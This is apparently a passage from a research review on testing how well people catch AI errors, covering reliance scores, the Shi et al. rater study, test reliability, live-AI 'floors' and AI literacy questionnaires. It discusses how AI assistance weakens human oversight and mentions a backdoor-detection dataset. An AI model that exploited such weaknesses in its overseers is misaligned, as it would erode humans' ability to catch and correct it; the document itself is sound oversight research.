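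Berger and colleagues applied their model to ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its correct advice 34% of the time and resisted its wrong advice 80% of the time. These rates give a sensitivity of roughly 0.4 and a strong bias against changing one's mind. The researchers also calculated what would have happened if a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, had settled each disagreement. This person would have sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong, a sensitivity of roughly 0.5. By this measure, people who weighed the AI's advice were more attached to their first answer, but no better at telling good advice from bad than people who had not seen it.

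An examiner who looks at only one of the two scores can therefore mistake a trade-off for an improvement. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people correctly switched more often when explanations included examples than when explanations only pointed to features of the case, but they correctly refused less often with examples than without them.

A single combined score can rise even when people don't get better at catching errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding explanations raised a combined measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance, and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong.

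Researchers have not settled on a method. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten counted how often people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, ten used the scores that Schemmer and colleagues proposed, and two measured whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the final decision. Sixteen of the 22 reported accuracy. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI and eight how often people changed their answer, but neither measure shows whether they were right to do so.

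The choice of scoring method matters most when the person and the AI make the same mistake. Suppose an AI's draft report omits a bleed that the radiologist also missed when she read the scan first. The before-and-after method excludes this case, although it may be the most dangerous kind. Signal detection applied to flags counts it as a miss, but doesn't show whether she deferred to the draft or couldn't see the bleed. That difference would determine whether she needs training in using AI or in reading scans.

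The before-and-after method also has trouble producing scores for individuals. When the AI mislabels 8 of 16 reviews and people are right about 55% of the time on their own, each person has about four chances to switch correctly and four to refuse correctly. An expert who is right 90% of the time would have fewer than one chance to switch correctly. The scored cases also depend on each person's first answers, so two people with the same score may have faced cases of quite different difficulty.

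Requiring people to answer before they see the AI's answer may change the behaviour being tested. The techniques that Raees and Papangelis list as having improved reliance include ones that force people to think before accepting advice. A radiologist who normally opens the AI's draft straight away could therefore look more careful in the test than she is at work.

In their basic form, both methods give credit for an objection even when the reason for it is wrong. A reviewer who misses the bleed but flags the report over a harmless phrase still scores a hit. Examiners can prevent this by making candidates point to the error and correct it. Both methods also count a fatal error the same as a trivial one unless the examiner scores them separately.

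### How 416 raters did with and without AI help

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of results on safety-related judgements. In the study, 416 paid online raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from 8 datasets. The items included questions about cultural facts, logic puzzles, choices between two AI replies, and decisions about whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. Raters worked either alone or with one of two kinds of AI help.

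Without help, humans answered 62.5% of items correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, answered 65.3% correctly. The humans were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried to automate that choice across 260 combinations of datasets, models and confidence measures. Even the best rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 points lower than relying on whichever source was better overall.

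Raw accuracy was a poor guide to how useful a person or model was for checking Sonnet's answers. Humans were less accurate overall than Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

In one form of help, called Top-N, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. Raters saw the answers in random order, without Sonnet's confidence in each. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with it. But on the items Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Raters corrected about 500 of Sonnet's errors without help and about 280 with it.

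Overall accuracy barely changed because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. Human accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the 65.3% of items Sonnet got right, which added 4.8 points to the total. It fell by 16.1 points on the other 34.7%, which subtracted 5.6. With the second form of help, in which Gemini split the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about, overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy again fell on the items Gemini got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%.

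With Top-N, raters' accuracy on unsafe detailed plans for a household robot fell from 89.7% to 81.2%, while their accuracy on safe plans rose. We would expect this if raters had become more willing to accept plans in general, although a reduced ability to tell safe plans from unsafe ones could have contributed.

All these percentages describe committees of three people who rated each item in each condition, with the most common answer counted as the human one. Voting can make people look better than they are. On the held-out cultural questions, unassisted committees were right 71.0% of the time and individual raters 60.2%. In some early data, the unassisted committees on one dataset had about seven votes per item and the assisted ones roughly three, and this difference alone made AI help look harmful. Shi and colleagues removed that data. They also found that their software had discarded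 25.8% of unassisted answers on the cultural questions because people had typed them in an unexpected format, compared with 0.08% in one of the assisted groups. They recovered most of the discarded answers.

The comparison between conditions is observational. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. On the household-robot items, 11 people gave all the unassisted ratings and 21 others gave the Top-N ratings, so part of the gap could come from who took part. Still, it is hard to explain a fall of 16 points across 8 datasets, and a similar fall under a different kind of help from a different model, by differences between participants alone.

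The appendices show the same pattern for individual raters, so voting did not create it. With each dataset weighted equally, the average rater with Top-N was 10.7 points more accurate than the average unassisted rater on items that Sonnet got right, and 12.6 points less accurate on items it got wrong.

But these are averages over raters, and the paper contains no score for any one person. It doesn't show how much raters differed, whether some consistently resisted Sonnet's errors, or whether people who did well on cultural questions also did well on robot plans. The researchers also couldn't measure how far any one person's accuracy fell on a given dataset, because each person worked in only one condition there. Some people contributed to several datasets, so the ratings might help show whether individuals were consistent, but the researchers have not released them. The study is good evidence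 that AI help can weaken human checking on average, but it provides almost no evidence about whether oversight competence is an attribute of individuals.

### Who knows which outputs are wrong?

Every score so far depends on an answer key. Planting errors is an easy way to create one, and the examiner can adjust how hard the errors are to spot, but the key then covers only those errors. Suppose the 100 outputs in Carla's test also contained five natural errors that nobody had noticed, and five of her eight false alarms had correctly flagged them. Her true hit rate would be 21/25 and her false alarm rate 3/75, so her sensitivity would be 2.7 rather than 2.1. The faulty key would lower the sharpest reviewers' scores most, because they are the most likely to find errors the examiner missed.

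Natural errors, which the AI made by itself, are more realistic than planted ones, but someone has to find them first. An examiner might have several experts read each output independently, or wait for later evidence, such as a biopsy result. Errors that all the experts miss are left out of the answer key, which would make the test too easy. The examiner can also use planted errors to estimate the number of natural ones. If Carla catches 80% of the planted errors and also finds 8 natural ones, there are probably about 10 natural errors in all, provided they are as easy to spot as the planted ones. The examiner would need to check that assumption on outputs that experts had searched thoroughly.

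Even careful researchers end up with imperfect answer keys. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of a dataset's labels to be correct, and rejected some datasets because their labels came from an AI judge that no human had validated, but some doubtful items remained. In one, raters chose between two AI replies to a question about the harmful effects of music, and the reply that the original user had preferred counted as correct. That reply ended by asking about a film the user had seen. Raters without AI help chose it, while those with help chose the other reply after the AI objected that the mention of the film was unprompted. The film may have come up earlier in the conversation, in a part the raters had not seen, so it is unclear whether those who chose the other reply had reasoned badly. In another item, about a robot slicing a potato without guidance, the official answer is to refuse,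 which the researchers themselves call debatable.

The problem gets worse when the AI's output is too difficult for the examiners to judge. Reviewers can share a mistake, so their agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer key. In the data from Shi and colleagues, agreement within the committees was a weak sign of being right. When one correct and one incorrect committee answer were compared at random, the correct one had the higher agreement about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

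An older design avoids this difficulty by choosing test-takers who know less than the examiners. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The AI must know more than the test-takers but less than a group of experts, who take no part until they mark the answers. The test-takers have to get good answers from an AI they can't check against their own knowledge. In the experiment, people answered exam questions in specialist subjects and questions about long stories they had little time to read, and existing answer keys were used in place of experts. People who discussed the questions with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone or people working without it.

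Bowman and colleagues wanted to know whether a method of oversight worked, but their design could also be used to rank the people doing the overseeing. A hospital could give junior radiologists AI drafts on cases of rare conditions for which it already had biopsy results, and see who found the errors without specialist knowledge. It would also have to check which juniors already knew the conditions.

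The design needs tasks on which the AI still makes mistakes and somebody reliably knows the answer. Such tasks are getting harder to find. Shi and colleagues looked at more than forty candidate datasets, and the most common reason for rejecting one was that the AI already got nearly everything right. The AI scored 95.8% on one test of finding hidden backdoors in code.

When no expert can judge an AI's output, examiners can sometimes still build an answer key. They can plant a defect in software too complex for them to review, or use problems whose solutions a computer can check. If they can do neither, they have to test people on outputs with known answers and assume that those who do best there would also do best on outputs nobody can check, an assumption they can't test directly.

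## How long must a test be to rank people dependably?

Luck has a large effect on a short test of oversight. Suppose a radiologist who catches 70% of errors in the long run takes a test with ten planted errors. The typical gap between her score and her long-run rate is the standard error:

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

where p is her long-run catch rate and n is the number of errors. With p at .7 and n at 10, this comes to about 14 percentage points. If one colleague truly catches 80% of errors and another 60%, the weaker one will score higher on a ten-error test about one time in ten, and they will tie about one time in eight.

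The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of errors in the test, so halving it to 7 points takes 40 errors, and reducing it to 5 points takes 84. Collecting that many in ordinary work is hard. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer has to check about 500 to encounter ten errors, which takes nearly 17 hours at two minutes each. Encountering 84 errors takes about 4,200 outputs. Planting errors makes the test much shorter, though people may check differently when a quarter of the outputs are wrong.

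Separating sensitivity from response bias does not remove the problem. Carla's sensitivity of 2.12, from a test with 20 errors and 80 good outputs, has a standard error of about 0.37 by the usual approximation, and Elif's 1.96 has a standard error of about 0.41. An examiner with only these results can't say which of them is better at telling wrong outputs from right ones.

### What extra cases buy

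The standard error describes one person's score. How well a test ranks people also depends on how much they differ, which reliability takes into account. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows as a test gets longer:

reliability of k cases = (k × r) ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

where r is the reliability of a single case, here one report with one error in it. If r is .10, then 36 cases give 3.6 ÷ 4.5, or .80. Reliability rises because real differences add up from case to case while luck partly cancels out. A careful reviewer is careful on most of the 36 reports, but hardly anyone is lucky on most of them.

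A single-case reliability of .10 is plausible for error catching. We would get it if all the errors were equally hard and reviewers' true catch rates averaged 70% with a standard deviation of about 14 points. A test of ten such cases would have a reliability of only .53, and reaching .90 would take 81 cases. At a natural error rate of 2%, even the 36-case test would need 1,800 outputs to include enough errors.

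A test with a reliability of .80 will rank two randomly chosen people in the wrong order about 15% of the time, if ability and luck both follow bell curves. The figure is about 10% at a reliability of .90 and about 24% at .53. Most of these errors involve people of similar ability, so a test with a reliability of .80 can be quite good at finding the weakest reviewers in a department but poor at choosing between two middling ones.

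### Different people do well on different cases

The Spearman–Brown formula treats all error as a single quantity. Generalisability theory splits it by source, so testers can see whether they need more cases, more markers or more sittings. *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) gives the example of an essay test for which any suitable prompt and any suitable marker would do. A score on one essay depends on the person's general ability, the prompt's difficulty, the marker's strictness and how these interact. For example, a person may happen to know about the prompt's subject or write in a style that the marker likes.

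When everyone takes the same cases and has the same markers, hard cases and strict markers lower all the scores equally and don't affect the ranking. The combinations that involve the person do affect it:

reliability for ranking = P ÷ [P + PT ÷ t + PM ÷ m + E ÷ (t × m)]

P is the variance from real differences between people. PT is the *person-by-task interaction*, the variance that arises because different people do well on different tasks. PM is the person-by-marker interaction, the variance that arises because different markers favour different people. E is the remaining variance, t is the number of tasks and m is the number of markers.

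Suppose that P is 10, PT is 60, PM is 2 and E is 28. One task with one marker has a reliability of 10 ÷ 100, or .10, as before. But 36 tasks with one marker now give .69 rather than .80, because adding tasks doesn't reduce the effect of one marker's preferences. Reaching .80 would take 176 tasks with that marker, or 50 with two markers on every task. An oversight test mostly avoids this problem if candidates only flag outputs and their responses are scored against an answer key. The problem can return when examiners have to judge written corrections.

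In practice, markers have mattered much less than tasks. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) analysed hands-on tests from schools and the US military. Pupils worked out what was inside sealed electrical boxes or which paper towel held the most water. Marine riflemen carried out 35 tasks, such as setting up a helicopter landing zone or performing CPR, while two examiners scored each step. Navy machinist's mates did 11 tasks in a ship's engine room. Markers accounted for almost none of the variation in scores, while the person-by-task interaction (different people doing well on different tasks) accounted for about half or more.

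| Test | People | Variation from person-by-task interaction | Reliability of one task | Tasks needed for .80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 50 | 82% | .15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 49% | .21 | 15 |
| California science assessment | 120 | 48% | .32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 60% | .19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 150 | 55% | .12 | 35 |

The military results are the most relevant to oversight because they come from adults doing their own jobs. They suggest that an examiner who watches someone handle three or four AI failures, however realistic, will learn more about those failures than about the person. The figures cover tasks within one job, so they don't show whether oversight skill carries over from one kind of work to another.

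Making the tasks more alike is probably only a partial remedy. Shavelson and colleagues found considerable person-by-task variation even among the sealed boxes, which were nearly the same task, and pointed out that similar tasks may represent the job less well. A test made up entirely of wrong-side fractures might be fairly reliable but still be a poor measure of who notices a missing bleed. Sorting errors into types and sampling several of each would be better.

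A hospital that sets a pass mark needs slightly more cases than one that only ranks people, because a hard set of cases could fail someone whom an easy set would pass. For one task, reliability for judging people against a fixed standard was .14 in the Navy data and .09 in the Marine data, compared with .19 and .12 for ranking.

People also vary from day to day. When 26 pupils did two of the science tasks in May and again in October, 59% of the variation in scores came from pupils changing which task they did better on between the two occasions. The reliability of one task on one occasion was only .04, partly because nearly all these pupils scored high. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a later paper from the same research group, reports the objection that if people do each task only once, an apparent difference between tasks may partly be a difference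 between occasions. A radiologist who tests badly one afternoon may be weak on those cases or just tired. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, based on more than 250 people who took tests over several days, concludes that measuring a stable trait may require more than one session. A hospital with 36 cases would therefore probably do better to spread them over three mornings than to use them all in one.

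### Why strong effects can give poor rankings

Many experiments on over-reliance show large average effects, but a task that reliably misleads people often doesn't reveal who is most easily misled, so these experiments may not work as oversight tests. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) demonstrated why, using seven well-known laboratory tasks.

In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, such as the word "red" in blue ink. The conflict slows people down, and this effect replicated in every attempt in a large multi-laboratory project. Hedge and colleagues had students do this and other tasks twice, three weeks apart. In two groups of students, the size of a person's slowdown had a retest reliability of .60 and .66. For the flanker task, in which people report the direction of an arrow while ignoring its neighbours, reliability was .40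 and .57, even though everyone had done 240 trials in each condition. For some effects in a third group, it was close to zero.

The explanation is that differences between people add noise to an experiment but are what a ranking measures. An experiment therefore gives the clearest result when the manipulation affects everyone by about the same amount, while a test ranks people less reliably when they are more alike. For example, a test with 36 planted errors has a reliability of .80 if true catch rates have a standard deviation of about 14 points, but only about .30 if the standard deviation is 5 points. The errors and the amount of luck are almost the same in both cases.

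Measuring over-reliance usually adds a second difficulty, because a person's susceptibility is the difference between two scores, such as accuracy without AI advice and accuracy with it. If both scores vary by the same amount,

reliability of the difference = (average reliability − correlation) ÷ (1 − correlation)

where the correlation is between the two scores. If each score has a reliability of .80 and they correlate .70, the reliability of the difference is only .33. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of what they share, which is mostly real ability, and keeps the errors of both. In the flanker data, response times in the two conditions had reliabilities of .74 and .66 in one group, but the difference between them had a reliability of .40.

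In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered the proportion of correct answers by 17.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9. The average effect is very clear, but each person saw only about six questions. With so few, the standard error of one person's score can be as high as 20 points, which is larger than the effect. The experiment also compared people who had access to advice with others who did not, so it did not measure how much any individual lost. The average result is therefore not a good reason to use this task as a hiring test.

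People may still differ enough in reliance for a better test to rank them. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed 65,840 answers from 1,621 people, many of whom had received fixed AI advice with explanations. Among those who had advice, the tendency to defer to it sometimes varied nearly as much as judgement did, with standard deviations of 0.45 to 0.73 for deference and 0.73 to 0.90 for judgement on the same statistical scale. If that holds for overseers, the main obstacle is that the tests are too short, which is easier to fix than a lack of real differences between people.

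### Would the same people do well again?

Studies of reliance on AI rarely report split-half reliability, which compares scores on two halves of one test, or retest reliability, which compares scores from two sittings. Retest figures are especially hard to find.

In their main dataset, Riedl and Weidmann estimated how well 667 people answered questions alone and with an AI. Most people answered only three questions alone. The typical uncertainty about one person's solo ability (0.91) was larger than the spread between people (0.85), and the researchers accept that any one person's rank has limited reliability. They also estimated each person's ability to work with AI twice, on questions the AI could solve by itself and on questions it couldn't. The two estimates correlated .80, with a plausible range of .53 to .96. This encouraging result is the closest thing in their data to a split-half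 check on skill with AI. But the correlation is a model's estimate of how the underlying abilities relate across the group, so an employer using the actual scores would still have to allow for the error in each one.

*Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz, 2026) gives more conventional figures. In the study, 780 employed adults in Türkiye worked through 24 scripted business problems, such as choosing a supplier. For each problem, they made a first decision, judged an AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. The recommendation was wrong in half the problems. Internal consistency, a measure of reliability based on how far people who do well on some items also do well on others, was .877 for the full set. The standard error of a total score was about two problems, so someone who got 14 right might plausibly have a true score anywhere from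 10 to 18.

The eight problems designed to test error detection had an internal consistency of .726. By the Spearman–Brown formula, about 12 such problems would reach .80 and about 27 would reach .90, far fewer than in the earlier example. These are probably underestimates, because everyone took the test only once. Anything that helped or hurt a person throughout that sitting, such as a quiet room or a bad night's sleep, counts as a real difference between people. Mizrak and colleagues list retesting and alternative versions of the test among the evidence they would need, and advise against using the test on its own for hiring or promotion.

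The nearest available retest study used advice from a human, not an AI. Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024), in *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, had 39 people bet on a lottery in 153 trials, twice, two weeks apart. On each trial they saw the true odds and a video of an adviser who was sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. Overall accuracy had a retest reliability of .61, but most other measures, including how often people followed the advice, were below .50. Practice explained only a small part of the inconsistency. The sample was small, and people did one session in a brain scanner and the other wearing electrodes, which may have affected their behavior. Still, 153 trials did not produce a stable measure of how much people rely on advice, and the test by Mizrak and colleagues has only 24 problems.

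Poor reliability is also a problem for employers who don't want to rank anyone. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* shows that poor reliability shrinks the observed differences between groups. Suppose a training course improves error catching by half a standard deviation. On a test with a reliability of .50, the improvement would look like about a third of a standard deviation. Detecting it would take roughly twice as many people as with a perfectly reliable test, so an employer could easily mistake a useful course for a worthless one.

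Careful design can make a short test reliable. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* reports that modified laboratory tasks, including a flanker task and a combination of the Stroop task with a similar one, gave reliable individual scores in under 100 trials. The designers carefully adjusted the tasks and gave people a reason to process the conflicting information. An oversight test could similarly require candidates to deal with the AI's argument.

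### Choosing errors that tell people apart

A better choice of errors can also shorten a test. Item response theory is a family of models giving the chance that a person of a certain ability succeeds on an item of a certain difficulty. A common version is

F = 1 ÷ [1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty))]

where F is the chance of success and a, the item's *discrimination*, is how steeply that chance rises with ability. Someone whose ability matches the difficulty succeeds half the time. The item's *information*, meaning how much it adds to the precision of the ability estimate, is a² × F × (1 − F). The standard error of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of the total information.

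Since F × (1 − F) is largest when F is one half, an error gives the most information about people who have an even chance of catching it. It gives about a fifth as much about someone who has a 95% chance of catching it. A long test can therefore still rank people badly if it is full of glaring errors. The eight error-detection problems in Mizrak and colleagues' test measured people somewhat above average most precisely and were less precise towards both extremes. A hospital trying to identify its weakest reviewers would want easier errors than one trying to identify its best.

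### When candidates can use a live AI

Overseers may have an AI available while they check another system's work, and an employer may want to test them under the same conditions. The candidate can then ask the AI to do the test. Peh and colleagues develop a measurement theory for this problem. They work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test called the SIAA Standard. It is a *work-sample test*, in which candidates do part of an actual job, and it covers productive use of AI as well as checking. In one format, candidates correct an AI draft after code has inserted errors into it. The designers had tried instructing the AI to state a falsehood itself, but it refused in all five runs.

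The central idea is the *AI floor*, the chance of passing an item by handing in what the AI produces, without using the tested skill. Suppose that people who can do the human part of an item pass it, and that everyone else copies from the AI and passes with probability c. If F is the chance of being able to do the human part, the chance of passing is

P = F + (1 − F) × c = c + (1 − c) × F

This has the same form as the *three-parameter model* that testers use for multiple-choice questions, where c accounts for lucky guesses. The parameter c is called the lower asymptote because even a person with no ability passes at that rate. A guess among four options is right about a quarter of the time, but an AI floor can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

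A floor makes people look more alike. Suppose one candidate has an 80% chance of being able to do the human part and another has a 20% chance. With a floor of .5, their chances of passing are 90% and 60%, so a gap of 60 points has shrunk to 30. For people whose ability matches the item's difficulty, the item keeps (1 − c) ÷ (1 + c) of its information. The test therefore needs (1 + c) ÷ (1 − c) times as many items to be equally precise:

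| AI floor | Information kept | Items needed, compared with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 82% | 1.2 times |
| .20 | 67% | 1.5 times |
| .30 | 54% | 1.9 times |
| .50 | 33% | 3 times |

A test that needed 36 cases without AI would need about 108 with a floor of .5. The test loses more information about weaker candidates. Someone with a 20% chance of doing the human part would give only a sixth of the information they would give without AI, so live-AI tests may be least precise for the people an employer most wants to identify.

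Unlike with guessing, designers can estimate the floor from copying before anyone takes the test, by having the AI attempt each item many times. If copying fails in all of five runs, the floor could still be as high as .45 at the 95% confidence level, and showing that it is below .10 takes 29 failures in a row. The SIAA Standard screens new items with five runs, so an item could pass and still have a floor high enough that the test needs 2.6 times as many items.

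### How few items survived copying

Designers also have to simulate the best way of cheating, which may not be the simplest. A candidate might paste in the whole task, paste it in pieces, or pass on each new message as it arrives. In October 2026 the SIAA team saved about 700 runs of such strategies, all with one commercial model, while developing its first 16 main questions and a shorter starting-level check.

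Many features that make work hard for people made no difference to the AI. It noticed conflicting figures in all ten runs of one task and followed written rules in all ten of another. When it had both a draft containing errors and the source material, it corrected every error in all 15 runs. A simple test of planted errors may therefore work poorly with a live AI, because people may pass just by giving it the draft and the source. An AI agent that answered simulated customers overnight made no improper refunds or cancellations, even with a one-line instruction, so a test using it would give people no chance to show that they would have stopped a failure.

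Ten of the 16 questions held up against plain copying based on the submitted work alone. Five others relied on follow-up questions that candidates answer about their work with the AI switched off, and one had to exclude the AI altogether. Against the strongest copying strategies the researchers could construct, only three of the ten held up in every condition. Two of these were protected because the task required either information that arrived later or an action such as stopping an automated process. The third was a checking question. Three more held up only if the candidate pasted once and did not relay later messages.

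The three surviving questions suggest that an oversight test with a live AI is possible but expensive to build. The evidence is still weak because it comes from simulations, not real candidates. The team revised questions until the model used to test them failed, so the results look better than they would with a fresh model. The team's own AI assistant marked the runs, and most conditions had only five or ten. Since the researchers have a commercial interest in the test, an independent study with real people trying to pass by copying the AI would be worth much more than further simulations.

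The follow-up grading tests were also simulated. Of 155 answers produced by plain copying, one reached the passing standard. This suggests that lazy candidates would rarely pass, but it is little evidence about candidates who use the stronger strategies. When each area of competence had only one item, a single careless mistake could fail an otherwise strong candidate, because the rules require a pass in every area. Using two shorter items per area mostly fixed this. Reliability within each area matters more when candidates must pass every area. A competent candidate with an independent 90% chance of passing each of six areas would pass all six only 53% of the time.

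### The AI changes between candidates and between years

The same model can answer the same request differently, so one candidate may get an obvious mistake to correct, another a subtle one and a third no mistake at all. Generalisability theory treats this variation as a source of error in addition to the person-by-task interaction. Suppose real differences between people have a variance of 10 and all other sources have a variance of 90 per item, so that 36 items give a reliability of .80. If the AI's randomness adds another 20 per item, the test needs 44 items for the same reliability. Designers can estimate this variance by replaying identical requests. In a simple checking test, they can avoid it by giving everyone the same saved output, but then they no longer test how people question an AI or respond to what it does next.

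Replacing the model causes a larger problem, because it can change every floor that depends on the AI's mistakes. Even small edits to the materials can change a floor. In nine out of ten runs of one SIAA question, the AI left a fault that a careful person would have removed. After the designers added six facts that had no bearing on the human task, it left the fault in only four out of ten. On those figures, the floor for someone who pasted the whole task would rise from about .1 to about .6. The test would then need 4 times as many items as a test without a floor, up from 1.2 times. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, but a new model could produce a change of this size without any edit to the question.

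Scores would rise as the AI improved, even if people's skill stayed the same. A candidate with a 60% chance of doing the human part would pass 64% of the time with a floor of .1 and 84% of the time with a floor of .6. An employer who compared this year's scores with last year's might conclude that applicants had become better overseers when only the AI had improved.

Peh and colleagues therefore treat a change of model as a new version of the test. The designers have to estimate every floor again, retire items that the AI can now pass, and link the old and new scales through items that appear in both versions. The difficulty of these linking items shouldn't depend on the model, which is true of questions that candidates answer without the AI. Keeping the old model would avoid this work and keep scores comparable, but the test would then measure how well candidates oversee a system their employer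 may no longer use.

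## Do AI literacy tests and questionnaires measure oversight skill?

Tests with planted errors are long and expensive to build, and designers have to recalibrate those that use a live AI whenever the model changes. Questionnaires and multiple-choice tests about AI are much cheaper. Some take about three minutes, and nobody has to find or plant errors for them. An employer might reasonably hope that people who score high on them will catch the AI's mistakes.

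### Ratings, quizzes and habits

In many of these instruments, people rate their own abilities. *Meta-Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale* (Carolus, Koch and colleagues, 2023) presents a typical one, MAILS, in which people rate 34 statements from 0 to 10. Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024) cut it to ten statements in *MAILS*. In one of these, people rate how well they can assess the advantages and disadvantages of using an AI. Three statements in the full version cover "persuasion literacy", which sounds close to resisting a wrong argument, but people only estimate their own ability, without having to respond to an argument.

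Knowledge tests have right answers. In *GLAT*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) wrote 20 multiple-choice questions about generative AI, on topics ranging from technical terms to copyright. In one of the questions closest to oversight, an AI has summarised a research paper on screen time and children's attention. The candidate must choose whether to accept the summary, ask the AI for more detail, compare the summary with the paper, or get a second summary from another AI. In a pilot study, 72% of 200 students answered correctly. They knew they should check the paper, but the question doesn't show whether they would do it, or whether they would notice a mistake if they did. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* by Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025) presents AICOS, a longer test for adults.

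Other scales cover habits and attitudes. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) describes the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, developed through six studies with 1,341 people. Respondents rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with 13 statements such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable". Five statements are about checking, four about wanting to understand AI, and four about its wider effects, including environmental ones. The total score is the average of the three parts' scores, so a third of it has little to do with whether an output is correct.

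Verí also reviews scales of trust in AI, dependence on it and ways of relying on it. On one scale, students describe how they just used AI to solve a problem, and part of their score reflects "thoughtless" use, which is close to complacency. Trust is harder to interpret as a skill, because trusting a reliable system is sensible. A three-item trust scale predicted whether people intended to rely on a system, but not whether relying on it would be right.

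The table gives reliability figures for some of these instruments. CAILS, a 24-item questionnaire for student teachers, represents the self-ratings.

| Instrument | What people do | Reliability | Validation sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAILS | Rate themselves in four areas | .84 to .91 per area | 314 student teachers |
| GLAT | Answer 20 questions | .80 | 355 students |
| AICOS | Answer 51 questions | .83 | 514 German-speaking adults |
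| Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale | Agree or disagree with 13 statements | .88 | 376 US adults |

These figures measure internal consistency, and a questionnaire can easily score high on that. Someone who wrongly believes they are careful will say so on all five checking statements, and that consistency counts towards the scale's reliability. Scores are less stable over time. When 92 students took Lau and colleagues' scale twice, a week apart, their scores correlated .70, and in a group of 122 people tested two weeks apart the correlation was .65. The reliability of a knowledge test can also vary between groups. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025), for example, reports .76 for GLAT.

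### Do people who rate themselves highly know more?

Self-ratings correlated only weakly with demonstrated knowledge when Verí combined three studies that had measured both in the same people, so employers can't simply use whichever is cheaper. The correlations were .21 among 120 adults, .04 among 514 and .05 in a study of 2,131. The pooled estimate was .055 (95% interval −.047 to .156), which means the two measures shared about 0.3% of their variation. Even at the top of the interval, they would share only 2.4%.

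Knowledge tests correlate much more strongly with each other than with self-ratings. AICOS correlated .58 with another test of AI knowledge, and its 12-item short form correlated .59. Random error doesn't explain the low correlation between self-ratings and knowledge tests. The short form of AICOS has a reliability of .71. If the short form of MAILS had a reliability of .80, correcting their correlation of .05 for error in both would raise it only to about .07.

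Still, the pooled estimate is weak. All three studies come from one research programme, tested German speakers and used MAILS for the self-ratings. The largest has 77% of the weight, and its figures are inconsistent. A correlation of .05 among 2,131 people should give a p-value of about .02, but the reported value is .11, which would fit a sample of about 1,000. Without that study, the pooled correlation is .107, and the interval, −.747 to .828, excludes very little. Verí also knew of other possible comparisons, including one among professionals, but had not finished extracting their figures.

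Another study, of 288 teachers, correlated four parts of a questionnaire with three parts of a knowledge test. The 12 correlations ranged from .07 to .24. Verí left them out of the main estimate because many compare different subject matter, but adding their average raises the pooled correlation to .079. The true correlation could well be higher than .055, but none of these studies suggests that a self-rating can replace a knowledge test.

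A knowledge test, in turn, covers only part of oversight. Of the four areas into which Verí sorts existing measures, control of AI agents has the least coverage. The review draws on 24 publications and rates 20 instruments or families of instruments, and 17 of them have no content on controlling agents. Verí's list of agent-supervision skills includes:

- giving an agent no more access than its task requires
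- noticing that new evidence has made its plan obsolete
- deciding whether to continue, go back to an earlier working version or start again
- asking for evidence that a check ran, and not just accepting the agent's word

None of the instruments covers them all. Of the two that come closest, one measures how teams behave in a game, and the other measures how trainees in a US Navy robotics programme handle a realistic task. The search wasn't exhaustive, so it may have missed a suitable test. But an employer hiring people to supervise coding agents can't assume that a general AI literacy test covers the skills the job requires.

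### A questionnaire that predicted accuracy

The obvious weakness of statements about checking is that most people say they check. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey of 1,503 people in May 2025, in which about 75% of those who answered a question about checking said they did it at least some of the time. The statements still have some use, and the last of Lau and colleagues' six studies provides the best evidence in their favour.

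In that study, 191 US adults completed the critical-thinking scale and a fact-checking task. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o showed them six true and six false statements, and they marked each as correct, incorrect or unsure. Half of the statements had a working link to a relevant page. The rest had an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link. The researchers varied which statements had which links, so that an easy statement would not always come with good evidence.

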